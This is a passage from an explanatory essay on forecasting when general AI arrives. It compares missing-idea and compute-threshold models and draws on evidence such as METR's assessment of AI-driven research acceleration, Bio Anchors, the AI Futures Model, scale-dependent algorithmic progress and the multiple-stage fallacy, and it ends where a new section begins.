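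The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 are rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Finding them took about 10^23 FLOP, a third of what was used to train GPT-3. In 2012, that much compute would have cost between $13 million and $65 million, several times the cost of the largest training run of 2020. Also, nobody in 2012 was training language models large enough for the rules to matter.

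ZeRO, from 2019, is a method of spreading a model's training across many chips so that they don't all need to store the same information. It took negligible computation to develop, and someone could have worked it out by hand in 2009. But its inventors tested it on hardware almost 600 times as fast as the machine used for the transformer. In 2009 there would have been little need for the method, because a typical neural network fitted on one computer.

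In two of these cases, researchers with older hardware could have had the idea but would have had little reason to pursue it. For a forecast, the relevant discovery date is when someone recognises the idea as the missing one. That idea could already have been published but tested only at a small scale. In that case, more compute would help mainly by letting people test neglected ideas. Three successful ideas are a small sample, though, and all come from a field that already had plenty of compute.

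### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can also save compute by choosing their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI models on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each problem. A model that matched the best expert's score with half the compute earned a multiplier of 2.

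Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.4), and GPT-4, from 2023, had one of 0.03. The best multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

In the CES formula, better experiments multiply K. A lab that gets 2.3 times as much from each hour of computing is equivalent to one with 2.3 times the compute, so a ceiling of 4 rises to about 9. This is the most promising way around a bottleneck, because it works even if labour can't replace experiments.

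Jaffe and Sherburn also made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. Its efficiency with compute rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%. This is a direct example of labour replacing compute, but the confidence interval for the efficiency change runs from a 14% loss to more than a doubling. In another test they hid the scoring rule for four of the problems, since real research seldom has one, and the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more. That drop wasn't statistically significant either. All of the experiments were small and gave quick, clear results, so a lab working on frontier models should probably expect a smaller benefit.

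### Evidence from inside one company

Anthropic may provide the natural experiment that the growth rates did not, because AI has increased the company's research labour while its compute has stayed roughly on its earlier trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

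Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful for estimating ρ.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra labour the doubling implies. Growth in training compute also drives capabilities and hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and ρ is 0, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff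 put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

With ten times the labour, the CES formula gives a pace of 2.3 at ρ = −0.5 and 3.2 at ρ = 0. The estimates are rough enough that both results are compatible with algorithms improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's value of −0.4 lies between these two, so it is compatible as well. At ρ = −1 the pace cannot exceed 2, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence unless the experiments also became more efficient. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion without this calculation. He thinks the acceleration rules out the strongest bottleneck views that economists have put to him, but he always found it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck somewhat later, and that remains possible.

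A small trial independently supports part of this account. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. But the participants all already knew what to improve and how to measure it.

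### Cheap researchers and the discovery hazard

Suppose compute stays fixed and the discovery hazard starts at 5% a year and is proportional to the pace of research. The median wait for the idea is then 14 years if labour stays at today's level. With 100 times the labour, the wait falls to 4.2 years at ρ = −0.5, 2.3 years at ρ = −0.2 and 1.4 years at ρ = 0. With unlimited labour, it falls to 3.5 years at ρ = −0.5 and about five months at ρ = −0.2.

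The discovery could therefore come much earlier even with a severe bottleneck. At ρ = −0.5, the first hundredfold increase in labour saves almost ten years, and all further increases together save about eight months. After that, only more compute, or better use of it, would shorten the wait much.

The exception is gated discovery, where the chance of finding the idea is zero until compute reaches a threshold. Before then, even a thousand times as much cheap labour could help only by lowering the threshold, for instance by finding a smaller experiment that gives the same answer.

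### Incremental improvements and missing ideas

Nearly all of this evidence concerns improvements to systems that already work. In that work, researchers know what they want to improve, can measure whether a change helps, and get a small gain from each success. A missing idea might not raise any existing score at first, and researchers might not know which one to look at.

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, from routine tuning to work with at least one component that doesn't exist in the literature. None reached the most original category, nor did any of some 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. No human submission reached it either, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI models are less original than people. The results suggest that a 40-hour task on one GPU with a clear target doesn't require new ideas. The multiplier measures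 how efficiently a researcher combines and adapts known ideas.

AI models are also weakest at judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended work to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs as borderline above its bar, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gives an early answer of no, based on a new Epoch AI test called InnovationEval.

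A forecaster can allow for this gap by treating as uncertain how much AI systems that do research would help find the missing idea. Suppose there is an even chance that these AI researchers raise the discovery hazard from 5% to 20% a year, and an even chance that they help only with incremental work and leave it at 5%. The chance of finding the idea within ten years is 86% in the first case and 39% in the second, which averages to 63%. If ten years of intensive AI research passed without the idea being found, the probability of the second case would rise from 50% to 82%, and the expected hazard would fall from 12.5% to about 8% a year.

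## When ideas reduce the compute needed

Incremental improvements reduce the compute that a given capability requires, though they may never reveal a missing idea. If today's methods would produce general AI at some enormous scale, enough of these improvements could lower the compute needed to an attainable amount. Most compute-centric forecasts model ideas as reductions of this kind.

### Effective compute

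*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that an innovation such as better filtering of training data lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. An innovation that cuts the compute needed to a third triples effective compute.

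Let C(t) be the physical compute of the largest training run in t years, A(t) the efficiency of algorithms compared with today's, and R the compute that general AI would take with today's algorithms. General AI arrives when

C(t) × A(t) ≥ R

Suppose R is nine orders of magnitude more than today's largest run, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, and reaches R in 8.3 years.

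In this model, more compute makes up for less algorithmic progress and vice versa, whereas in the later-of-two model no amount of compute makes up for the missing idea. If algorithms stopped improving today, growth in compute alone would cover the nine orders of magnitude in about 15 years. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would take about 19 years, if they could still improve that much. Forethought estimates that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would remain after AI had automated AI research.

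No single idea is strictly necessary either. If someone found an idea today that cut the compute needed by three orders of magnitude, six orders of magnitude would remain and general AI would arrive in 5.6 years, 2.8 years sooner than without the idea. That is the most time the idea could save, and it would save less if found late. If someone found it in year 7, general AI would arrive at once, 1.3 years early. With a discovery hazard of 5% a year, the idea brings general AI forward by about ten months on average.

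### Ideas that compute can't replace

The same example covers a missing idea if the idea is worth enough. Let t_with be the date when effective compute would be sufficient if people had the idea from the start, and t_without the date when it would be sufficient if they never had it. Then

T = max(t_with, min(t_without, T_idea))

General AI can't arrive before t_with, the time when compute is sufficient if the idea is known. From then on, it arrives once someone has found the idea or compute has grown enough to do without it. The table keeps t_with at 5.6 years and the discovery hazard at 5% a year, and varies how much compute the idea saves.

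| Compute saved by the idea | Arrival without the idea | Chance that the idea comes before that | Average wait for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 8.3 years | 34% | 7.5 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 15 years | 52% | 11 years |
| 30 orders of magnitude | 33 years | 81% | 17 years |
| No amount of compute is enough without it | Never | 100% | 21 years |

In the last row, t_without is infinite, so the formula becomes max(t_with, T_idea), which is the later-of-two model. Insight-centred forecasters who talk about a missing idea mean that R is infinite until someone has the idea and finite afterwards.

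The two middle rows overstate what compute alone could achieve, because nobody could pay for compute to grow fourfold a year for 33 years, or probably even for 15. If growth slows enough, an idea that reduces the compute needed by ten orders of magnitude is in practice as necessary as one that no amount of compute could replace. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year in every row until someone finds the idea, so a forecaster can't tell from the trend which row is right.

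### Brains and evolution as measures of the requirement

Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimated R from biology. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra made several guesses, or anchors, for the compute needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and gave each a weight. She then projected effective compute forward until it reached them.

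The central anchors assume a system with about the computing power of a human brain. The compute needed to train it depends on how far ahead it must learn to plan, from seconds to years. A system that waits a year to find out whether a plan worked needs much more compute to learn from each plan.

The highest anchor is the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Alexander gives this as 10^45 FLOP, while Davidson's 2021 report used 10^41. At twelvefold annual growth, compute would cover that 10,000-fold difference in less than four years.

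The evolution anchor is the limiting case in which compute replaces even the missing idea. Evolution produced human brains without a theory of intelligence, by generating variations and keeping the ones that survived. If a large enough search on computers would do the same, R is finite no matter what researchers fail to understand, and the last row of the table can't be right. But the anchor counts only the computation in brains, leaving out the animals' environment, and it assumes that evolution wasn't unusually lucky. Even at 10^41 FLOP, the search would take about 14 orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4's training run, so an insight-centred forecaster can accept the argument and still say that no affordable amount of compute is enough. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained, fairly in the case of this anchor, that the whole report was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law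 would continue, which would eventually provide enough compute even to simulate evolution.

Cotra distinguished two kinds of algorithmic progress. One was the chance of a breakthrough, the missing idea, that would make training broadly feasible when it had been impossible or its difficulty "astronomically large". The other was steady improvement. Her main source for this was OpenAI's finding that the compute needed for image recognition had halved every 16 months. Commercial programs for a class of optimisation problems had improved slightly faster, halving their running time every 13 months for 21 years.

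She assumed slower progress than either. Researchers could work directly on those benchmarks, but nobody could tune a transformative AI that did not exist yet, and training one might require separate progress on vision, language and movement. She forecast that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

### Which inputs were wrong

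Alexander thinks Cotra's median date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. He uses a 2025 analysis by John Crox to compare her inputs with Epoch AI's data. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and efficiency grew threefold.

Cotra's forecast has efficiency growing 1.3-fold a year, which implies that physical compute grows about 2.8-fold, for a combined rate of 3.6-fold. Alexander estimates that the gap remaining in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to close at that rate. Correcting only the growth of physical compute shortens this to 18 years, correcting only the growth of efficiency shortens it to 13, and correcting both shortens it to 12. About three-quarters of the error in the growth rate therefore came from algorithms. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices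 were close, but she did not account for training runs getting longer.

So the largest error concerned ordinary ideas. Alexander argues that no paradigm shift of the kind Eliezer Yudkowsky expected has occurred since 2020, and that researchers found efficiency gains much faster than the image-recognition test had suggested. That test was easy by 2020, and measured progress can be ten times slower on an easy task than on a hard one. This success for the compute-centric approach is limited, because we'd expect smooth progress up to 2026 if R is finite, but also if current methods improve smoothly and then stop short of general AI.

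A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that one bad input explained the error in Cotra's forecast. The commenter suggested that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. When she later moved her forecast earlier, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from and that nearly everything else was right. More usefully, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values instead of distributions for quantities like the rate of algorithmic progress. This made the forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

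### Making efficiency depend on research

In Cotra's model, the forecaster chooses how fast algorithms improve. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a successor by Davidson in which the speed of improvement depends on research spending. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, improvements get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research.

A slowdown in investment delays general AI more if it also slows efficiency gains. In the worked example, suppose investment slows and compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. If efficiency still triples every year, general AI takes 11.6 years. If growth in research spending also halves, and efficiency eventually grows at half its former rate, the wait approaches 16.7 years, twice the original.

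The model also lets AI do some of the research. Davidson estimated that training AI that could perform all cognitive tasks would take about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training AI that could perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value, though he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. With only humans doing the research, he calculated roughly that crossing this gap would take eight years, and a more careful calculation gave 12. When AI took over a growing share of the research, the time fell to about five years. The median across random draws of all the inputs was three years.

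Davidson used the same requirements as Cotra, but got a median date of 2043 instead of 2053. The difference came from AI's contribution to research, a higher limit on spending, and the possibility of running AI systems on enormous amounts of compute. His model doesn't allow for a missing idea. It assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for general AI in 2020, given two to five years for experts to experiment with it, and that researchers reach general AI by improving and scaling up current methods. According to Alexander, Crox's version gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates.

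In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a more general theory, in which several kinds of research feed into one another and into the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this theory to identify when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Better algorithms make AI systems better researchers, and they also make the next improvement harder or easier to find. Progress accelerates if these two effects together cause a 1% gain in efficiency to raise the absolute pace of improvement by more than 1%.

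The same paper estimates how strong the second effect has to be. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from models that had gained about 16 points since February 2025, which works out at 9% a point. Staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but the return per point also seems to be rising. The estimate dates from September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

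### Benchmarks instead of brains

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, keeps effective compute but drops the comparison with the brain. The group estimated how much effective compute is required by extrapolating how METR's time horizon for software tasks grows with effective compute, and guessing how long a horizon an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is a system so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model then follows AI's effect on research, first through coding and later through better choices of experiments. Its translation from research ability to general ability is very rough, as the group says.

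The target is much closer than a brain-sized training run, and the evidence comes from AI. But extrapolating a benchmark assumes that reaching the target requires no missing idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, has been unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because the methods have overcome so many supposed limits. He finds two of these claims more plausible: current systems may be unable to keep learning after training, and they may need too much data. Overcoming either limit could require a missing idea, and the model has no separate term for one.

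The forecasts have moved several times. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cut the AI Futures Project model's 33 parameters to eight. Using deliberately conservative assumptions, it predicted nearly complete automation of AI research in late 2032.

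In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. One is based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, reaching the requirement in spring 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, though the same people chose the inputs for each. In an appendix, AI Futures Project admitted that treating training compute as the single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

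By November the model's forecasts had proved too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by then was under 4%. They all now expect that AI will become able to replace every human AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. As with Cotra's report, the main error was underestimating how fast research would improve algorithms.

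### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these models multiply physical compute by an efficiency factor that is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

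They first removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the transformer, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested still gave a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

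Researchers trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one item at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla scaling laws added a factor of 3.7, again mostly at large scale, and changes that help equally at every scale added a factor of 2.6. Together, these ideas reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. With only 10^16 FLOP, the same ideas would reduce it by a factor of about 20.

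A single efficiency factor can't describe an idea like the transformer. Suppose its advantage grows as the power *s* of compute. Effective compute is then proportional to

C × C^s = C^(1+s)

and part of what looks like progress in algorithms is really growth in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point: an improvement of this kind acts like faster growth in investment. In the worked example, suppose all of the threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from using known ideas at larger scale. Then *s* is about 0.79, since 4^0.79 is 3. The two explanations agree as long as compute grows fourfold a year, but not if it slows.

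| Growth of physical compute | Wait if efficiency triples every year regardless | Wait if efficiency gains come only from scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 8.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.4-fold a year | 14 years | 34 years |
| None | 19 years | Never |

The measured rate of progress also depends on the design used as the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the transformers become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, simply because they get larger, while their advantage over a plain transformer stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who measures efficiency against an old design and then multiplies it by compute may count the same growth twice.

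*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the quality of algorithms and C is compute. While A is below C, capability rises in proportion to A. Once A exceeds C, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Capability therefore never exceeds C², so no idea can reduce the compute needed below the square root of the capability required. Enough compute can still make up for poor algorithms.

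The evidence is not settled. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged gains that grow with scale to be negligible. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. They also left out the reasoning methods introduced since. Results for newer ideas are mixed. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes to training whose advantage increases with scale, while *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a more standard design needs 13% to 29% more compute to match its new one, with no trend across four scales. The index behind several current forecasts can't settle this, because its developers assumed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*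 (2025) that an improvement helps equally at every scale and left the alternative for future work.

Even if past gains depended on scale, future gains may not. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for ideas that would work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for ideas that help at the scale they already had. But if the best ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, a shortage of compute would also make those ideas harder to recognise.

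## Several routes, and the danger of counting too many conditions

The models so far include one missing idea and one compute threshold. But there may be several ways to build general AI. Some researchers are improving today's neural networks and others want to copy the brain, and each route may need its own idea and its own amount of compute.

### The earliest route sets the date

Each route is ready on the later of its two dates, and general AI arrives when the first route is ready:

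T = min(T₁, T₂, …), where each route's date is max(T_idea, T_compute) for that route

Let F₁(t) be the chance that the first route is ready within t years, and so on for the others. If the routes are independent, general AI is still absent only when every route has failed:

F(t) = 1 − [1 − F₁(t)] × [1 − F₂(t)] × …

Suppose the main route is the running example, which has a 20% chance within ten years. Adding one unlikely route with a 2% chance raises the total to 21%. Adding ten such routes raises it to 34%, and adding twenty raises it to 46%. Leaving out one unlikely route therefore changes the forecast little, but leaving out all twenty would more than halve it.

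Routes are rarely independent, though, because they mostly run on the same chips. With ten routes like the one in the running example, the chance of general AI within ten years would be 89% if their compute thresholds were unrelated, but just under 50% if they all shared one threshold. With so many ideas to look for, someone will almost certainly have found one by then, so the chance in the shared case is essentially the chance that compute passes the threshold.

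### Doubt about whether an idea is missing

A forecaster may instead be unsure whether general AI needs a new idea at all. This is easy to confuse with having two routes, but the calculation is different. If q is the probability that an idea is missing, the forecast is a weighted average of two models:

F(t) = q × F_idea(t) × F_compute(t) + (1 − q) × F_compute(t)

In the running example, general AI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if an idea is missing and a 50% chance if only compute is missing. A forecaster who thinks the two cases are equally likely should forecast the average, 35%. Treating the cases as two open routes with unrelated thresholds would give 60%, which is too high because only one of the cases can be true.

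| Years from now | General AI, if an idea is certainly missing | General AI, with a 50% chance that no idea is missing | Chance that no idea is missing, if general AI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 15% | 44% |
| 10 | 20% | 35% | 38% |
| 15 | 40% | 57% | 29% |
| 20 | 63% | 82% | 0% |

The median wait falls from about 17 years to about 13. The proportional change is greatest at the start, when the later-of-two model gives very low chances. The first-year chance rises from about 0.25% to 2.6%. Even a forecaster who is 90% sure that an idea is missing should put the first-year chance at 0.7%, almost three times the figure for someone who is certain.

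The last column shows how the forecaster's doubt should change if general AI does not arrive. After ten years, it would still be absent in 80% of the cases where an idea is missing and in 50% of the cases where none is. The two possibilities started out equally likely, so the chance that no idea is missing falls from 50% to 38% (50 out of 130). The drop is modest because a shortage of compute could also explain the delay, but by year 20 only a missing idea can explain it.

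### A list of ten conditions

Adding routes makes a forecast earlier, and adding requirements usually makes it later. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten requirements in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took this to mean AI that costs $25 an hour or less, includes robots for physical work, and is already in use on a large scale. This is a much higher bar than general AI, and they thought AI as intelligent as people but too expensive to employ could well come sooner.

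| Condition | Chance by 2043, given the conditions above it |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
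| War does not delay it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not delay it | 90% |
| A depression does not delay it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The algorithm condition amounts to finding a missing idea. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed to four tasks that years of work had not solved: walking, driving, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. They concluded that "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side", though they could not tell whether it was one thing or several. They put learning at 40% because they believed people acquire skills through a long series of attempts, each building on the last. For example, an AI chef that must taste one soufflé before adjusting the next can't make a hundred any faster than a human chef.

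For the cost condition, they estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. That is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's median estimate, mainly because they attributed far more computation to each neuron. An Nvidia H100 chip delivered about 10^15 useful FLOP per second and might cost $2.50 an hour to rent in bulk. Matching the brain would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so they looked for savings of about five orders of magnitude. They expected better chips to provide one or two. The rest would have to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain. They were very uncertain how much it would need, and gave a 10% chance to each of ten orders of magnitude, from 10^16 FLOP per second or less to 10^25 or more.

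The resulting 16% depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Almost two-thirds of it comes from the lowest category, 10^16 or less. Moving the whole range down by one order of magnitude raises the 16% to 25%, and moving it down by five, close to Carlsmith's figure, raises it to 65%.

The algorithm and cost conditions are the closest counterparts to the idea and the compute in a later-of-two model. The chance that both are met is 9.6% by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own numbers, or 39% with the lower estimate for the brain. The other eight conditions, which concern learning speed, robots, mass production and disruptions, reduce the 9.6% to 0.4%.

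### What has changed since 2023

The evidence for the first three conditions looks weaker than it did. Opinion about the algorithms was still divided in October 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought at the time that AI agents did poor work and would take another decade. Wiblin was preparing an explanation of why forecasts were getting longer, and the mood reversed just as he finished the research. AI systems now prove long-open theorems and complete a day's skilled programming, so slow progress on worms and driving looks like a poor guide to cognitive work, though something may still be missing.

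They also weaken the argument that AI will learn slowly, at least where a computer can check the answers. Critics of the paper had objected that language models learn in months from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Sanders replied that the slow part is repeatedly trying a system in the world, collecting data on how it did and retraining it, rather than any single training run. This is still a reasonable worry about jobs such as teaching children to swim, but less so about mathematics or programming.

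Thirty H100s, about enough to run one copy of a frontier model, would cost $75 an hour and deliver less than a three-thousandth of the computation that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain. The cost condition isn't settled, because today's models can't do everything a person can, but the low end of the range should now get much more than 10% probability per order of magnitude.

The chip condition is also still open. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that the target could take between about 300,000 and 1 billion wafers, the discs manufacturers cut into chips. Nvidia was then using roughly 20,000 a year for its AI chips. They doubted that investors would pay for the upper end while returns were uncertain. Capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year does at least show that investors will commit enormous sums before general AI exists.

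Their paper also argues that AI that falls short of the target would not speed up progress much, because research in 2023 was limited by what companies would spend rather than by a shortage of clever people. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before is hard to reconcile with that claim. If early systems help meet several conditions at once, the probabilities further down the list should all be higher.

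### When multiplying is legitimate

Multiplying a list of probabilities is always correct if each one assumes that all the earlier conditions have been met:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The mistake is to use the chance that B or C had at the outset. Suppose each of ten conditions has a 50% chance of being met because nobody knows whether technology will advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, each condition has an 80% chance, and if slowly, 20%. Multiplying ten 50% chances gives about 0.1%. The true chance that all ten are met is half of 0.8¹⁰ plus half of 0.2¹⁰, or 5.4%, more than fifty times as much. Anyone who had seen the first nine met would be almost certain that technology was advancing quickly and would give the tenth an 80% chance.

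With only two conditions, the same mistake gives 25% instead of 34%. A rough assumption of independence therefore tends to distort a later-of-two model much less than a list of ten conditions.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the careless version the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by imagining six stages with a 50% chance each. The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* says that a low forecast may have been reasonable at the time. The error was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only a 50% chance at each of the last two.

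Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) questions whether multiplying the probabilities of successive stages deserves to be called a fallacy. Online shops, for example, use the method to estimate how many visitors will buy something. But a shop can measure what share of the people who fill a basket go on to pay. A forecaster of general AI has no past cases from which to measure how often enough chip factories get built once the algorithms exist.

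Allyn-Feuer and Sanders devoted part of their paper to this objection. They say their probabilities are conditional, and that without the earlier successes they would have given chip production a substantially lower chance than 46%. They also increased their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because governments would have more reason to act if they saw such AI coming. When they applied the same list to 2100, they got 41%, which shows that the method doesn't always produce a tiny number.

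These replies are fair but don't cover every case. Critics pointed out that much of the 30% risk of delay from war comes from chip factories being concentrated in Taiwan. If production has already grown massively, as the condition on chips requires, the factories are likely to be more spread out. The authors accepted that they may have relied too much on where chips are made today.

The cost condition and the chip condition have a similar problem. By the paper's figures, about 94% of the chance of meeting the cost condition comes from systems that run on 10^17 FLOP per second or less. Yet its estimate of how many chips an AI workforce would need allows for up to 10^18 FLOP per second per system. If the cost condition is met, that upper figure is unlikely, although training could still require a great many chips.

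Timing also links the conditions. The paper assumes that success by 2043 would probably come near the end of the period, so even a short disruption could delay it past the deadline. It advises readers who expect success within five or ten years to substantially lower the probabilities they assign to disruptions. But in its online calculator, readers adjust the ten numbers one at a time. A reader who becomes more hopeful about algorithms and doesn't change the other nine numbers will get too low an answer.

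### Conditions that can make up for one another

Even correct conditional probabilities give the wrong overall probability if some of the conditions aren't necessary. For instance, efficient algorithms can make up for expensive chips. Suppose general AI needs four orders of magnitude of savings, and that chips and algorithms are each independently equally likely to supply zero, one, two, three or four. Requiring at least two from each gives a 36% chance of success. Requiring only that the two add up to at least four gives 60%, because it includes the cases in which one supplies fewer than two and the other makes up the difference.

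Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this mistake within the cost condition by combining the two sources of savings properly. Critics objected that they make it in the list as a whole. An extremely good algorithm might learn quickly, run cheaply, control mediocre robots well and need few new factories. The list treats these as four further conditions after the algorithm, and their probabilities are right only if each one allows for how good that algorithm might be.

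The authors replied that their steps are generic and assume no particular design. They firmly assume only that the systems will run on semiconductor chips, which seems safe for 2043. They also invite anyone who thinks a condition is unnecessary to set it to 100%. General AI that does only cognitive work doesn't need robots, and setting that condition to 100% raises the result from 0.4% to 0.7%. General AI could also exist before it is widespread, so it may not need massive growth in chip and power production. Setting that condition to 100% as well raises the result to 1.4%.

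More seriously, the list has five kinds of event that could cause a delay but none that could make up for lost time. One critic added three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the project back on schedule raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. The authors agreed that this was reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

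But almost all of that 14% comes from the three new guesses, and each event would have to overcome every obstacle that had put the project behind schedule. If each had a 1% chance instead, the total would be about 3%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns about this opposite error, in which a long list of alternatives makes almost anything look likely. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give a combined chance of 18%, but a forecaster who is uneasy about going lower than 5% and assigns 5% to each will get 40%.

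## What the joint models say about the two camps

Forecasters who wait for an idea and forecasters who extrapolate compute can both state their views in a formula that came up with ideas that save compute:

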